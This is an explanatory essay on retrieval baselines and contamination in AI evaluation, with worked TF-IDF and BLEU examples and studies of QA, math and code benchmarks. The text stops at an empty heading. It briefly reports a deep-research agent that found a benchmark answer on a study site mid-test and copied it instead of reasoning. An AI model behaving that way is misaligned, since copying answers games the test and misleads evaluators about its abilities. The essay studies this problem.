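# Retrieval baselines as a test of whether AI evaluations measure more than lookup

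## What comparing a model with lookup can show

Researchers usually measure what an AI model can do by giving it a set of questions and counting the right answers. A retrieval baseline is the score a search method gets on the same questions by finding existing answers. If search alone does as well as the model, a high score on those questions is weak evidence that the model can solve problems.

Take the question "What is 12 × 12?" One pupil reads 144 off a multiplication table on the classroom wall. Another learned the table by heart last year and writes 144 from memory. A third has never seen a table, works out 12 × 10 and 12 × 2, and adds 120 to 24. All three get full marks, and a teacher who sees only the answer sheets cannot know who did what. The teacher would learn more from 13 × 12. A table that stops at 12 × 12 does not contain that answer, as *Representation in large language models*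 (2025) points out in discussing whether language models work like lookup tables, so the pupil who multiplies now has an advantage. (Unless the wall has a bigger table on it, in which case 13 × 12 is no better a question than 12 × 12.)

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of this difficulty, a machine since nicknamed Blockhead that stores a reply to anything a person might say to it. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, its conversation would be indistinguishable from a human's, although it only fetches replies from a vast database. Nobody could store every possible conversation, but an AI test may have only a few hundred questions, and storing answers to those is practical.

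Such a test is usually a benchmark, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a standardised test of AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is "exact match", which checks whether the model's final answer equals the one in the key. Exact match ignores the working, so a researcher can't tell from the score how the model reached its answers.

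A baseline is a score from another source that helps readers interpret the model's score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends baselines because without one, nobody can tell whether 10% on a test is strong or poor. Familiar baselines include the score from random guessing (25% on a test with four options per question) and the score of human experts. A retrieval baseline shows how well one can score by looking up existing answers.

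### Lookup and recall

Retrieval, or lookup, means finding an existing answer in an outside source such as a table, a database or a web page. Recall means that a model reproduces an answer from its training data without consulting an outside source. A pupil who reads an answer off a multiplication table on the wall is using lookup, and a pupil who has memorized the answer is using recall. Both depend on someone else having done the multiplication, but they need different precautions, because covering the table stops only the first pupil.

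The International Network advises evaluators to disable internet access where a test does not need it, because models sometimes search for benchmark answers online. This prevents lookup, but models can still recall answers from their training data. To reduce recall, the Network suggests keeping questions or answers private so that they are less likely to end up in that data.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues note that it inflates scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts close variants of test questions as well as exact copies, which makes contamination much harder to rule out, since a search for the exact wording will miss a paraphrase. It also points out that a clean result does not stay valid for long, since a benchmark that is absent from training data now may be included in a later web crawl.

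Search-time contamination happens when a model finds test questions or answers on the web during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Tongyi Deep Research, an AI program that searches the web and reads pages before it answers. Partway through a medical question, it found the answer on the study-help site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and adopted that answer. Wang and colleagues grade such events by severity. At the mild end, the search results only include links to the benchmark. A worse case is a page that has the question's wording or source passage but no answer. The worst case is a page that has both the question and the answer, so the model only has to copy.

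Lookup of this kind leaves a record of searches and visited pages, which others can check if the developer shares it. Recall leaves no such record, so it is hard to prove. If a model completes a sentence from a novel word for word, it may have met the novel in training, or the sentence may be so ordinary that any competent model would have guessed the ending. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers set a baseline here too, by running the same procedure on comparable texts that were not in the training data. They should accept a claim of memorisation only if the suspect text scores above a threshold set from those texts. Anyone who attributes a high evaluation score to memory needs a similar comparison to support the claim.

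### A program with a collection, a person with a search engine

The term "retrieval baseline" is used for two quite different things. One is a nearest-neighbor baseline, a program that finds the stored example most similar to a test question and reuses its answer. It searches a fixed collection that the researcher has chosen and can inspect, and anyone with the same program and collection can reproduce the score. The program does not reason about the question, so its score comes from similarity alone.

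An internet-only control is a group of people who attempt the task with ordinary web search and no AI model. They search the open web, which nobody can inspect in full and which changes constantly. They also question what they read, combine partial answers and fill gaps with what they already know, so their score reflects their thinking as well as lookup. It measures what people could already achieve without the model.

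That is the comparison that matters in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Such an evaluation aims to measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with a model than with the resources they already had. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, insist that the people without AI should keep their search engines and documentation, because taking these away would make the group look weaker than it is and the model look more dangerous. Marginal risk applies the same idea to society as a whole and is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as web search. The difference matters because, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out, a language model can produce accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens, but such information is already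 public on the internet.

The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a test's answers are all on the web, scattered over obscure pages. A nearest-neighbor program with those pages in its collection might score as well as the model, in which case the test gives no evidence that the model does more than lookup. A person with a search engine and one afternoon might find only half the answers, so the model would be a real help to that person even if it only recalls them. Conversely, a model may work out from scratch something that anyone could have found in a minute. That ability is worth knowing about, but it gives no uplift.

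### When retrieval matches the model

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a nearest-neighbor program and a model each get 60 right. The equal scores don't show whether the model did more than lookup. Lookup was enough to earn that score, but the model may still have worked out all 60 of its answers.

Total scores also don't show which questions the model and the lookup program each got right. If both score 60 out of 100, their correct answers must overlap on at least 20 questions, so the model could have solved anywhere from 0 to 40 that the program missed. At 40, the equal scores would hide a large difference between the two, though lucky guesses could account for some of it if the test is multiple choice. Finding the actual number requires comparing their answers question by question.

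Researchers on language understanding have already had a version of this argument. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of this input, such as the hypothesis. If it scores well, the dataset contains clues that give away the answer. This baseline doesn't use retrieval, but people draw the same kind of inference from it, that because a model could pass by a shortcut, the models that pass must be taking it.

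Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object to that last step. They imagine teaching a person the task from examples that allow cheating. If the teacher hides the premises, the learner has to rely on the clues, but the same learner given whole examples may well learn the task the right way despite the clues. They call a strong baseline one of several "agnostic warning signs", meaning that it shows only that models might be ignoring what matters. To find out whether models do, they edited premises so that the right answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same, and checked whether the model's answer changed too. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), a study of training data that resembles test questions, likewise warns against taking its evidence as "debunking" language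 models.

### When the model scores higher

Now suppose the model scores 85 and the program scores 60. The test evidently requires more than that program could do with that collection. This is useful to know, but it is far from enough to show that the model reasoned its way to the extra answers.

When a model answers questions that a lookup program misses, a better retriever might have found those answers too. If the collection holds an answer under different wording, a program that compares words will miss it, but one that compares meanings may not. The model may also be recalling answers from its training. It was probably trained on far more text than the researcher put in the collection, and its lead may only reflect that difference.

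Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) conclude in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a failed baseline shows only that a dataset is "not broken in one specific way". To demonstrate this, they built a deliberately flawed dataset by adding a code word to each sentence in natural language inference pairs. The two code words together give the label: A in the premise with B in the hypothesis always means "true", A with F always means "false", and A with D means "open". A baseline that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance, because A by itself is compatible with all three labels. The dataset therefore passes the usual check, yet a model that sees both sentences can get a perfect score by reading the code words, without understanding either sentence.

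In retrieval, each search method that fails to match the model's score rules out one explanation of that score. Feng and colleagues compare the procedure to hypothesis testing, because somebody thinks of a way to cheat and then checks whether it works. Nobody can list every way to cheat, but a lead over several strong and different retrievers is still much better evidence that an evaluation measures more than lookup than a lead over one weak retriever. A researcher who reports only the weak one makes the model look good by giving it an easy comparison.

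### What the retriever can do and what it can find

Both readings therefore depend on choices the researcher makes before the test, including what to put in the collection. Any model that can answer some of the questions will beat a program that searches an empty collection. If the collection contains the answer key, the program scores 100% and no model can do better, so the result shows only that the answers exist.

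The useful collections lie in between, and each suits a different question. If the collection is the practice material that comes with a benchmark, the comparison shows how far the test questions repeat the practice questions. If it is the model's own training data, the comparison bears on recall, because the program can copy only what the model could have remembered. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because they need access to the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* could examine the training data of the model Olmo3 only because its developers are unusually open about how they made it. To measure what the public can already find, the collection has to be the current web, with people searching it. The result then depends on their skill and the hours they get, as a program's result depends on its search algorithm.

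A stronger retriever also makes the distinction between lookup and solving less clear. Someone with a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 can still answer 13 × 12 by looking up 144 and adding 12. That is mostly lookup, but the addition is a small piece of real arithmetic. Similarly, a search program that rewrites questions, adjusts numbers and combines passages does some of what people mean by "solving". If a model only ties with such a retriever, the result is less damning than a tie with a program that only copies.

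The right comparison depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Since a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, psychologists, who measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly, have asked whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues define this as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon, and *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) has evaluators state the claim explicitly before they try to validate it. If the claim is that a model knows many facts, the test should measure recall, and a good retrieval score does not weaken the claim. A claim that the model reasons also depends on how it reached the answer, so repeating a memorised answer does not count. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI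 researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, whereas people who want a model to file their taxes need to know whether it can do mathematics.

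## How a nearest-neighbor baseline answers test questions

A nearest-neighbor baseline answers a test question by reusing the answer of the most similar stored example, so it needs a measure of how similar two texts are. Researchers use the same procedure on program code and on gene and protein sequences, but it is easiest to follow with ordinary words.

### Measuring similarity

Common words distort a simple count of the words that two texts share. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares "I read about Einstein in a book" with "I studied Einstein through a book" and with "I roamed about in a castle". Each pair shares four of nine distinct words, so both score 4/9, even though the two Einstein sentences are closer in meaning. The castle sentence shares only "I", "about", "in" and "a" with the first sentence.

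The usual remedy is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which gives rare words more weight. Stanford University's *Information Retrieval and RAG* (2026), a set of lecture slides, defines it as the product of two numbers:

term frequency = 1 + log₁₀(times the word occurs in the text), or 0 if it does not occur

inverse document frequency = log₁₀(texts in the collection ÷ texts that contain the word)

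"Romeo" and "action" each occur 113 times in Shakespeare's 37 plays. But "Romeo" occurs in only one play, which gives it an inverse document frequency of 1.57, while "action" occurs in 31 and gets 0.08. "Good" occurs in all 37 and gets 0, so the program ignores it.

Each text thus becomes a vector, a list with one weight for every word in the vocabulary. Word order is lost, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same vector. Two formulas for comparing vectors matter here. Cosine similarity multiplies the two weights of each word, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the vectors:

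cosine(q, d) = Σ qᵢdᵢ ÷ (√Σqᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

Weighted Jaccard similarity, as *A Review for Weighted MinHash Algorithms* (2018) defines it, adds up the smaller of each word's two weights and divides by the sum of the larger ones:

J(q, d) = Σ min(qᵢ, dᵢ) ÷ Σ max(qᵢ, dᵢ)

Here q is the vector of the question, d is the vector of a stored text, and i runs over the words. With TF-IDF weights, both formulas give 0 for texts that share no weighted word and 1 for texts with identical vectors.

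The Stanford slides include an example search for "sweet love" among four short texts. "Sweet" occurs in three of the four, so its inverse document frequency is log₁₀(4/3) = 0.125. "Love" and "nurse" occur in two texts each and get 0.301. The query's vector is 0.125 for "sweet" and 0.301 for "love". In the text "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?", "sweet" occurs twice, which raises its weight to 1.301 × 0.125 = 0.163, and "nurse" and "love" each have a weight of 0.301.

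The products add up to 0.125 × 0.163 + 0.301 × 0.301 = 0.111. The query's vector has length 0.326 and the text's has length 0.456, so the cosine is 0.111 ÷ (0.326 × 0.456) = 0.747. For weighted Jaccard, the smaller weights add up to 0.426 and the larger ones to 0.765, which gives 0.557. The same sums for the other texts give:

| Stored text | Cosine | Weighted Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet sweet nurse! Love? | 0.75 | 0.56 |
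| How sweet is love? | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Sweet sorrow | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Nurse! | 0 | 0 |

The program would pick the text about the nurse, whereas a person would probably pick "How sweet is love?" That text scores lower because the query lacks "how" and "is", which count as rare words in a collection of four texts. In a collection of a million texts, those two words would have almost no weight, and the same text would be a nearly perfect match. The similarity of two texts therefore depends on what else is in the collection.

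### Borrowing an equation

Copying a stored answer works if it is also correct for the new question. A new math word problem usually has different numbers, so the old answer is wrong even when the story is the same. *How Well Do Computers Solve Math Word Problems?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with a program called SIM, which copies the equation stored with the old problem instead of the answer. SIM treats the equation as a template, with empty slots where the numbers were.

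Their example is an overnight mail service that charges 3.60 dollars for the first six ounces and 0.45 dollars for each additional ounce. How many ounces does a package weigh if it costs 7.65 dollars to send? SIM turns this text into a TF-IDF vector and finds the stored problem with the highest weighted Jaccard similarity. Suppose that problem has the template

n₁ + n₂ × (x − n₃) = n₄

SIM now has four slots and four numbers, and must decide which number goes where. It looks through all the stored problems with this template and picks the one with the smallest edit distance to the new problem, meaning the fewest words that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Suppose the numbers in that problem are 3.5, 5, 0.5 and 6.5, in that order, and its equation is 3.5 + 0.5 × (x − 5) = 6.5. The number that came second in the text went into slot n₃, and the number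 that came third went into n₂. SIM arranges the new numbers in the same way:

3.60 + 0.45 × (x − 6) = 7.65

Subtracting 3.60 from 7.65 leaves 4.05, which is nine times 0.45, so the package weighs 6 + 9 = 15 ounces.

SIM found a similar story that someone had already translated into algebra and rearranged the numbers, much as a pupil might look up 12 × 12 on a wall chart and add 12 to get 13 × 12. It does not analyze grammar or represent weights, prices or the idea that the basic charge covers the first six ounces.

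### SIM against trained systems

Huang and colleagues built the Dolphin18K collection to test how well computers solved such problems. It has 18,460 primary and secondary-school problems from the question-and-answer website Yahoo! Answers. The largest earlier collection they list had 1,878 problems. They compared SIM with KAZB and ZDC, two systems that had learned from solved problems how to choose a template and fill it in. Both could handle only linear equations.

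| Test problems | KAZB | ZDC | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, annotated by hand (2,675) | 10.7% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| All linear (10,644) | not finished in three days | 17.9% | 18.4% |
| All linear, each template at least six times (6,827) | not finished in three days | 21.7% | 20.2% |
| Alg514, an older collection (514) | 68.7% | 79.7% | 71.2% |

Later models have long surpassed these systems, so the percentages don't show what AI can do today. On Alg514, ZDC scored 79.7%, while a program that borrows equations from similar problems scored 71.2%. The second score makes it much harder to conclude from the first that computers were close to mastering school algebra. On the larger and more varied collection, ZDC's lead disappeared.

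ZDC beat SIM on Alg514. It also beat SIM by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on four subsets of Dolphin18K that left out problems with rare templates. Huang and colleagues attribute the high scores on Alg514 to repetition. Its 514 problems use only 28 templates, each at least six times, and a few templates account for almost half of the problems.

To check this explanation, they took the 2,021 linear problems in Dolphin18K that use the same 28 templates. SIM scored 33.7% on these, ahead of KAZB's 29.9% and ZDC's 30.1%. Then they randomly removed problems until each template was about as common as in Alg514. SIM's score rose to 43.0%, but KAZB's rose to 50.0% and ZDC's to 52.7%. A trained system can probably learn which templates are common and favor them in uncertain cases, whereas SIM uses its nearest neighbor's template, however rare it is. If so, much of ZDC's lead on Alg514 came from learning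 which templates were common in that dataset.

Reusing templates also limits the possible score, because 639 of the 2,675 hand-annotated linear problems have a template that no other problem in the set shares. SIM and both trained systems could therefore solve at most about 76% of the problems. They scored between 10% and 14%, so most of their mistakes must have come from picking the wrong template or filling it in wrongly.

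Trained systems later outperformed this kind of retrieval. In *Data-Driven Methods for Solving Algebra Word Problems*, Robaidek, Koncel-Kedziorski and Hajishirzi (2018) tested a retrieval program similar to SIM on three collections. It scored 43.5%, 45.6% and 47.2%, while a small neural network scored 53.0%, 62.8% and 57.9%. The network was better at choosing templates, but it too was limited to those from its training problems. Since neither program could write a new equation, the network's lead of about 10 to 17 points is not evidence of a different kind of ability.

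### Questions that repeat the practice set

Unlike a word problem, which requires at least some new arithmetic, a factual question may require no new work if somebody has already asked it. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examines three popular benchmarks in which a system receives a factual question without a passage to read. Natural Questions and WebQuestions come from search-engine queries, and TriviaQA comes from trivia websites. The makers of each benchmark divided its questions at random into training and test sets, and no question appeared word for word in both.

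Annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each benchmark with training questions that had similar answers. They found a paraphrase with the same answer for 32.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" matches the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall". In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. Answers recurred even more often than questions, with between 58% and 72% of test questions sharing an answer with a training question.

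Lewis and colleagues built two nearest-neighbor programs that find the most similar training question and return its answer unchanged. One compares TF-IDF vectors. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They set both against "closed-book" models, which answer from what they learned in training, and "open-book" systems, which first search Wikipedia. The scores on Natural Questions, in percent, were:

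| System | All questions | Question repeated | Only answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbor, embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder (open-book) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

The embedding program beat BART, a trained language model, by 0.2 points here, or about seven of 3,610 questions, which is effectively a tie. It won more clearly on TriviaQA, by 28.9% to 26.7%, and lost on WebQuestions, by 26.4% to 27.4%. The TF-IDF program lost to BART on all three. The abstract's statement that "simple nearest-neighbor models outperform" BART is true of only one program, on two benchmarks.

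The three columns on the right are more informative than the totals. BART answered almost no questions correctly when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. If about a third of the test questions repeat training questions, those repeats account for roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points. This is good evidence of recall, and it comes from sorting the questions by overlap, since the nearest-neighbor total alone could not have provided it.

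T5-11B, a much larger model, correctly answered 9.4% of the questions with no overlap. The nearest-neighbor programs can't answer any of these, because they can return only answers from the training set. T5-11B is a closed-book model and may have learned the facts from the general text it was trained on before it saw any practice questions, so its score doesn't show that it reasoned its way to the answers. Fusion-in-Decoder answered 34.5% correctly, but it retrieves 100 documents for each question. Much of its advantage over a nearest-neighbor program comes from searching a larger collection and using the retrieved text to produce an answer.

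### Choices that change the baseline

On factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' embeddings beat TF-IDF by 4.5 to 7 points, depending on the benchmark. Robaidek and colleagues found the opposite on word problems. They compared plain word overlap with the average of ready-made word embeddings, and the embeddings scored lower on all three collections, in one case 23.8% against 47.2%. Averaging may blur the words that determine which equation a problem needs, such as "more" and "times". Lewis and colleagues' embeddings came from a system trained to match questions with passages, which is much closer to the baseline's task. Researchers can't know in advance which method will score higher, so they have to try both.

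A larger collection usually helps. When Huang and colleagues enlarged SIM's collection from 500 to 9,000 solved problems, its score on a fixed set of 1,330 test problems rose from 6.5% to 18.4%. ZDC, trained on the same solved problems, improved from 5.5% to 13.1%. So the size of the collection can determine the result of a comparison, even when both systems get the same examples.

*PAQ* (2021) took this much further for factual questions, with a collection of 65 million question-answer pairs that a program had generated. A retriever that searched these pairs was as accurate as recent systems that find and read documents, and it beat closed-book models trained on the same pairs by over 15%. The collection was so large that it already contained many of the test questions. The program had done much of the work of answering in advance, when it turned text into questions and answers.

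Near-duplicates matter as much as the amount of data, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that the usual filters can miss them in current models' training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions and discussions of a question can remain after a developer deletes the question itself.

Some developers now look for paraphrases as well as shared wording. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models, describes a search for shared five-word sequences that gives rare words more weight. Overlap with the benchmark question makes up three-quarters of each suspect text's score, and overlap with the answer makes up the rest. For the examples used in later training, a second search compares embeddings by cosine similarity to catch questions that share a meaning but few words. Both searches use the methods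 of a nearest-neighbor baseline as a filter. Removing the matches made little difference to the model's scores on most benchmarks.

Whether to remove near-duplicates of test questions from a baseline's collection depends on what the baseline is for. They have to stay if the aim is to measure how much a test repeats its practice material, but they have to be removed if the aim is to measure how well similarity alone can answer new questions. Removing them from the baseline's collection but leaving them in the model's training data makes the comparison unfair, because only the model can then benefit from them.

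### Adding retrieval to a trained model

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) combines retrieval with a trained model in a system called kNN-LM, for "k-nearest-neighbor language model". An ordinary language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. kNN-LM leaves that model unchanged and adds a search through stored examples.

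To build the collection, Khandelwal and colleagues ran the trained model over its own training data, 103 million words and symbols from Wikipedia. For each position they stored the model's internal vector for the preceding text, along with the word that came next. When the system meets a new text, it computes the same kind of vector and finds the 1,024 nearest stored ones. Each neighbor adds e⁻ᵈ to the score of the word that followed it, where d is the squared distance between the vectors, so close neighbors count for much more. The system rescales the scores into probabilities and mixes them with the model's own:

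p(word) = λ × p(word from neighbors) + (1 − λ) × p(word from model)

The best value of λ on this data was 0.25. In one test passage about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War, the word to predict is "honour", which comes after "to" in a sentence about thousands of people gathering at memorials every year. The model alone gave that word a probability of 0.025. The search found an almost identical passage in the training data and gave "honour" a probability of 0.995. The combined probability is 0.25 × 0.995 + 0.75 × 0.025, or about 0.27, more than ten times the model's own.

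Retrieval reduced perplexity on the test set from 18.65 to 16.12. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. The model had already trained on every passage in the collection, so the improvement came purely from better access to text it had already seen. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a version of the model until it had memorized the whole training set. Mixing that version with the original model lowered perplexity by only 0.1 on the development data, compared with 1.9 for retrieval.

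A retrieval baseline that searches a model's training data can find passages that the model saw but does not reproduce, so a match does not prove that the model recalls the passage.

How much retrieval seems to help also depends on the scoring metric. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added the same kind of search to three newer language models, using one collection of mostly encyclopedic and news text and another of mathematics textbooks. With the textbooks, the perplexity of one of the models, Llama 2, on mathematical text improved from 7.90 to 7.23 (lower is better), but its accuracy on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K fell from 14.8% to 13.5%.

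They then made the search artificially perfect, so that the right answer was always among the neighbors. Perplexity on Natural Questions improved from 112.56 to 8.91, but accuracy rose from 23.6% to only 46.4%, so more than half of the answers were still wrong. With the ordinary search, the method was particularly weak on questions that require combining two facts. For a question about an actor who starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in *Twin Peaks*, the search returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* without checking whether they had appeared in *Twin Peaks*.

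## Code: copied answers, remembered fixes and new programs

Programmers who work on shared software record each change as a commit. A commit contains a diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and a commit message, a short note about what changed or why. Writing these messages is a chore, and many are poor or missing. In 2017, Jiang and colleagues trained a neural machine translation system, the kind used to translate German into English, to turn diffs into messages. It seemed to work well, but they did not look into why. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* and found that a program that copies old messages could do better.

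### Copying a commit message

The program is called NNGen, for "nearest neighbor generator". It needs no training, only a collection of past commits. To produce a message for a new diff, it takes four steps:

1. It counts the words and symbols in the new diff, ignoring their order, and does the same for every stored diff.
2. It picks the five stored diffs with the highest cosine similarity to the new one.
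3. It compares the new diff with each of these five again, this time by BLEU, a slower measure that takes word order into account, and keeps the best match.
4. It outputs the message that belongs to that diff, unchanged.

Researchers also use BLEU to score the finished messages. It comes from machine translation, and it measures how many runs of words a generated text shares with a human-written one:

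BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the generated text's words that also occur in the human text, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs that also occur there, and so on up to runs of four. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 unless the generated text is shorter than the human one. It is then e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the human text and c that of the generated text. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. For a whole test set, Liu and colleagues pool the counts from all the messages before calculating the score.

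An example in *Retrieve and Refine* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows why this formula favors copying. The paper is about code comments, which describe what a piece of code does. A programmer had described code that wakes a single paused process, or "thread", as "wake up at most one thread sleeping on this condition variable". A search found similar code with the comment "wake up all threads sleeping on this condition variable". That comment shares seven of its nine words with the right one, five of its eight two-word runs, three of its seven three-word runs and two of its six four-word runs. With a penalty factor of 0.80 for being two words short, it scores 41. A neural network wrote "wake up the thread if necessary", which scores 0 because it has no three-word run in common with the right comment.

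But the copied comment is wrong about how many threads wake up, while the network's comment is only vague. Copied text contains whole phrases written by people, and BLEU scores are highest when whole phrases match, even if the one word that matters is wrong.

### What the neural system had learned

Liu and colleagues used the same data as Jiang and colleagues, about 32,000 commits from popular Java projects on GitHub. NNGen scored 38.55, 21% higher than the neural system's 31.92.

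About 16% of the commits were noise. A bot wrote many of their messages, which consisted of "ignore update" and a file name. Others were human notes such as "update changelog", which anyone could guess from the name of the changed file. Without these commits, the neural system's score fell to 14.19 and NNGen's to 16.42, both less than half of what they had been, and NNGen's lead shrank to 16%. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop. Both the neural system and the nearest-neighbor program had earned much of their original scores by reproducing a bot's output rather than by describing code.

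NNGen was also over 2,600 times faster than the neural system when training time is included. The neural system trained for 24 to 38 hours on a graphics card, then took between 4.5 and 17 minutes to complete the test. NNGen completed the test in about half a minute on an ordinary processor.

Six PhD students then scored messages for 200 of the cleaned commits without knowing which system had produced each one. On a scale from 0 to 4 for closeness to the programmer's own message, NNGen averaged 1.46 and the neural system 1.34. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the two had almost the same share of high marks (27.8% and 27.4%). Both systems did poorly, and the copying program was about as good as the neural one.

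A tie in total scores doesn't show how the neural system got its answers, so Liu and colleagues also checked them one by one. In a sample of 200 messages from the original test set, they rated 71 as good. For 70 of these, they found a nearly identical message attached to a similar diff in the training set, which is much better evidence of copying than the total scores are.

They also looked at the 30 commits in the students' comparison where the neural system had beaten NNGen. In 20 of them, both messages were bad, and the neural system had merely started with the right verb. In nine others, its message was identical to one in the training set, so it had probably just found a better neighbor. The remaining message was new but gave the wrong version number, announcing the release of version 1.3.9 of the program HikariCP instead of 1.3.8.

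### Where the copied messages came from

The commits came from many projects, each with its own repository, which stores the project's code and history. Jiang and colleagues had split the commits at random, so the same repository could supply both test and training examples. Etemadi and Monperrus (2020), in *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours for Commit Message Generation*, found that in 60% of cases in the cleaned data, NNGen copied a message from the same repository as the new diff.

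On repositories with more than 50 stored commits, NNGen scored 17.06 when it could search the full collection, 17.64 when it could search only the diff's own repository, and 2.68 when it could search only the other repositories. So nearly all of its success came from repetition within projects, and adding tens of thousands of commits from other repositories slightly lowered its score.

Etemadi and Monperrus tested only nearest-neighbor programs, so their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that no existing technique learns much across projects. To find out whether the neural system also learns little across projects, they would have had to train it without the test repositories.

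Wei and colleagues' test of code comments did separate the projects. Their collection had about 1.95 million Java methods (short, named pieces of code) for training and 90,908 for testing. Its makers had removed duplicates and kept all the methods of a project on one side of the divide. This made the test much harder. A neural system called DeepCom, which had reached about 38 BLEU on older data, scored 14.21. Wei and colleagues also adapted NNGen to copy comments instead of commit messages:

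| System | How it produces a comment | BLEU | Raters' score for similarity to the human comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-NN | Neural network | 12.54 | not rated |
| DeepCom | Neural network | 14.21 | not rated |
| NNGen | Copies the nearest neighbor's comment | 18.89 | 1.21 |
| attendgru | Neural network | 19.42 | not rated |
| ast-attendgru | Neural network | 19.67 | 2.22 |
| Re²Com | Neural network that also reads the nearest neighbor's comment | 24.42 | 2.64 |

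Retrieval thus beat two of the four ordinary neural systems even without duplicates or shared projects. Close matches were probably much easier to find here than in the test on commit messages from other repositories, where NNGen scored 2.68, because NNGen had almost 90 times as many examples to search and programmers often reuse code from other projects.

NNGen and ast-attendgru are less than one BLEU point apart, but people rated the network's comments almost twice as similar in meaning to the real ones as NNGen's. A researcher who looked only at BLEU would have concluded that the network was hardly better than copying.

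### The neighbor as a draft

Re²Com uses the retrieved comment as a draft that the network can revise. When Wei and colleagues replaced the similar comments with random ones, its score fell from 24.42 to 14.61, so it relied on the draft.

*RACE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did the same for commit messages. It finds a neighbor by comparing the diffs' embeddings instead of their word counts. During training it has to take the second-nearest diff, because each example's nearest diff is its own, which comes with the right answer.

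A neighbor can be misleading, so RACE estimates how similar the two diffs are in meaning as a number λ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the representation of the retrieved message by λ and that of the new diff by 1 − λ, and a second network writes the new message from both. With a λ of 0.9, the retrieved message has most of the influence.

Shi and colleagues trained RACE on about 875,000 commits in five programming languages, and it beat all 11 earlier methods they compared it with. Pure copying was no longer competitive, but adding the retrieved message to CodeT5-base, a network already trained on a great deal of code, still raised its BLEU score by 16% on average. The retrieved messages evidently contained information that the network could not produce by itself, such as a project's usual phrasing.

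### Checking new programs for copied code

A commit message can earn points for being similar to the correct one, but a program has to pass tests, so a copied program that almost fits the problem gets no credit. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system presented in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022), wrote short programs to solve programming contest problems. Copying was an obvious concern because the system had trained on public GitHub code and solutions to earlier contests.

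Li and colleagues searched AlphaCode's training data for the longest stretch of text it shared with each of a set of correct AlphaCode programs. They did the same with programs by human contestants, which provided a necessary baseline because people reuse code too. The shared stretches were similarly long in both groups, though AlphaCode had slightly more of the very long ones. The shared text was mostly routine code for reading the input and contained little of the logic that solved the puzzle.

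This is good evidence against wholesale copying. A search for identical text would miss a remembered solution with new variable names, however, and it can't distinguish an algorithm that AlphaCode worked out from one that it had seen many times. (Human contestants also learn standard algorithms by heart, and nobody calls that cheating.)

### SWE-bench Verified and remembered fixes

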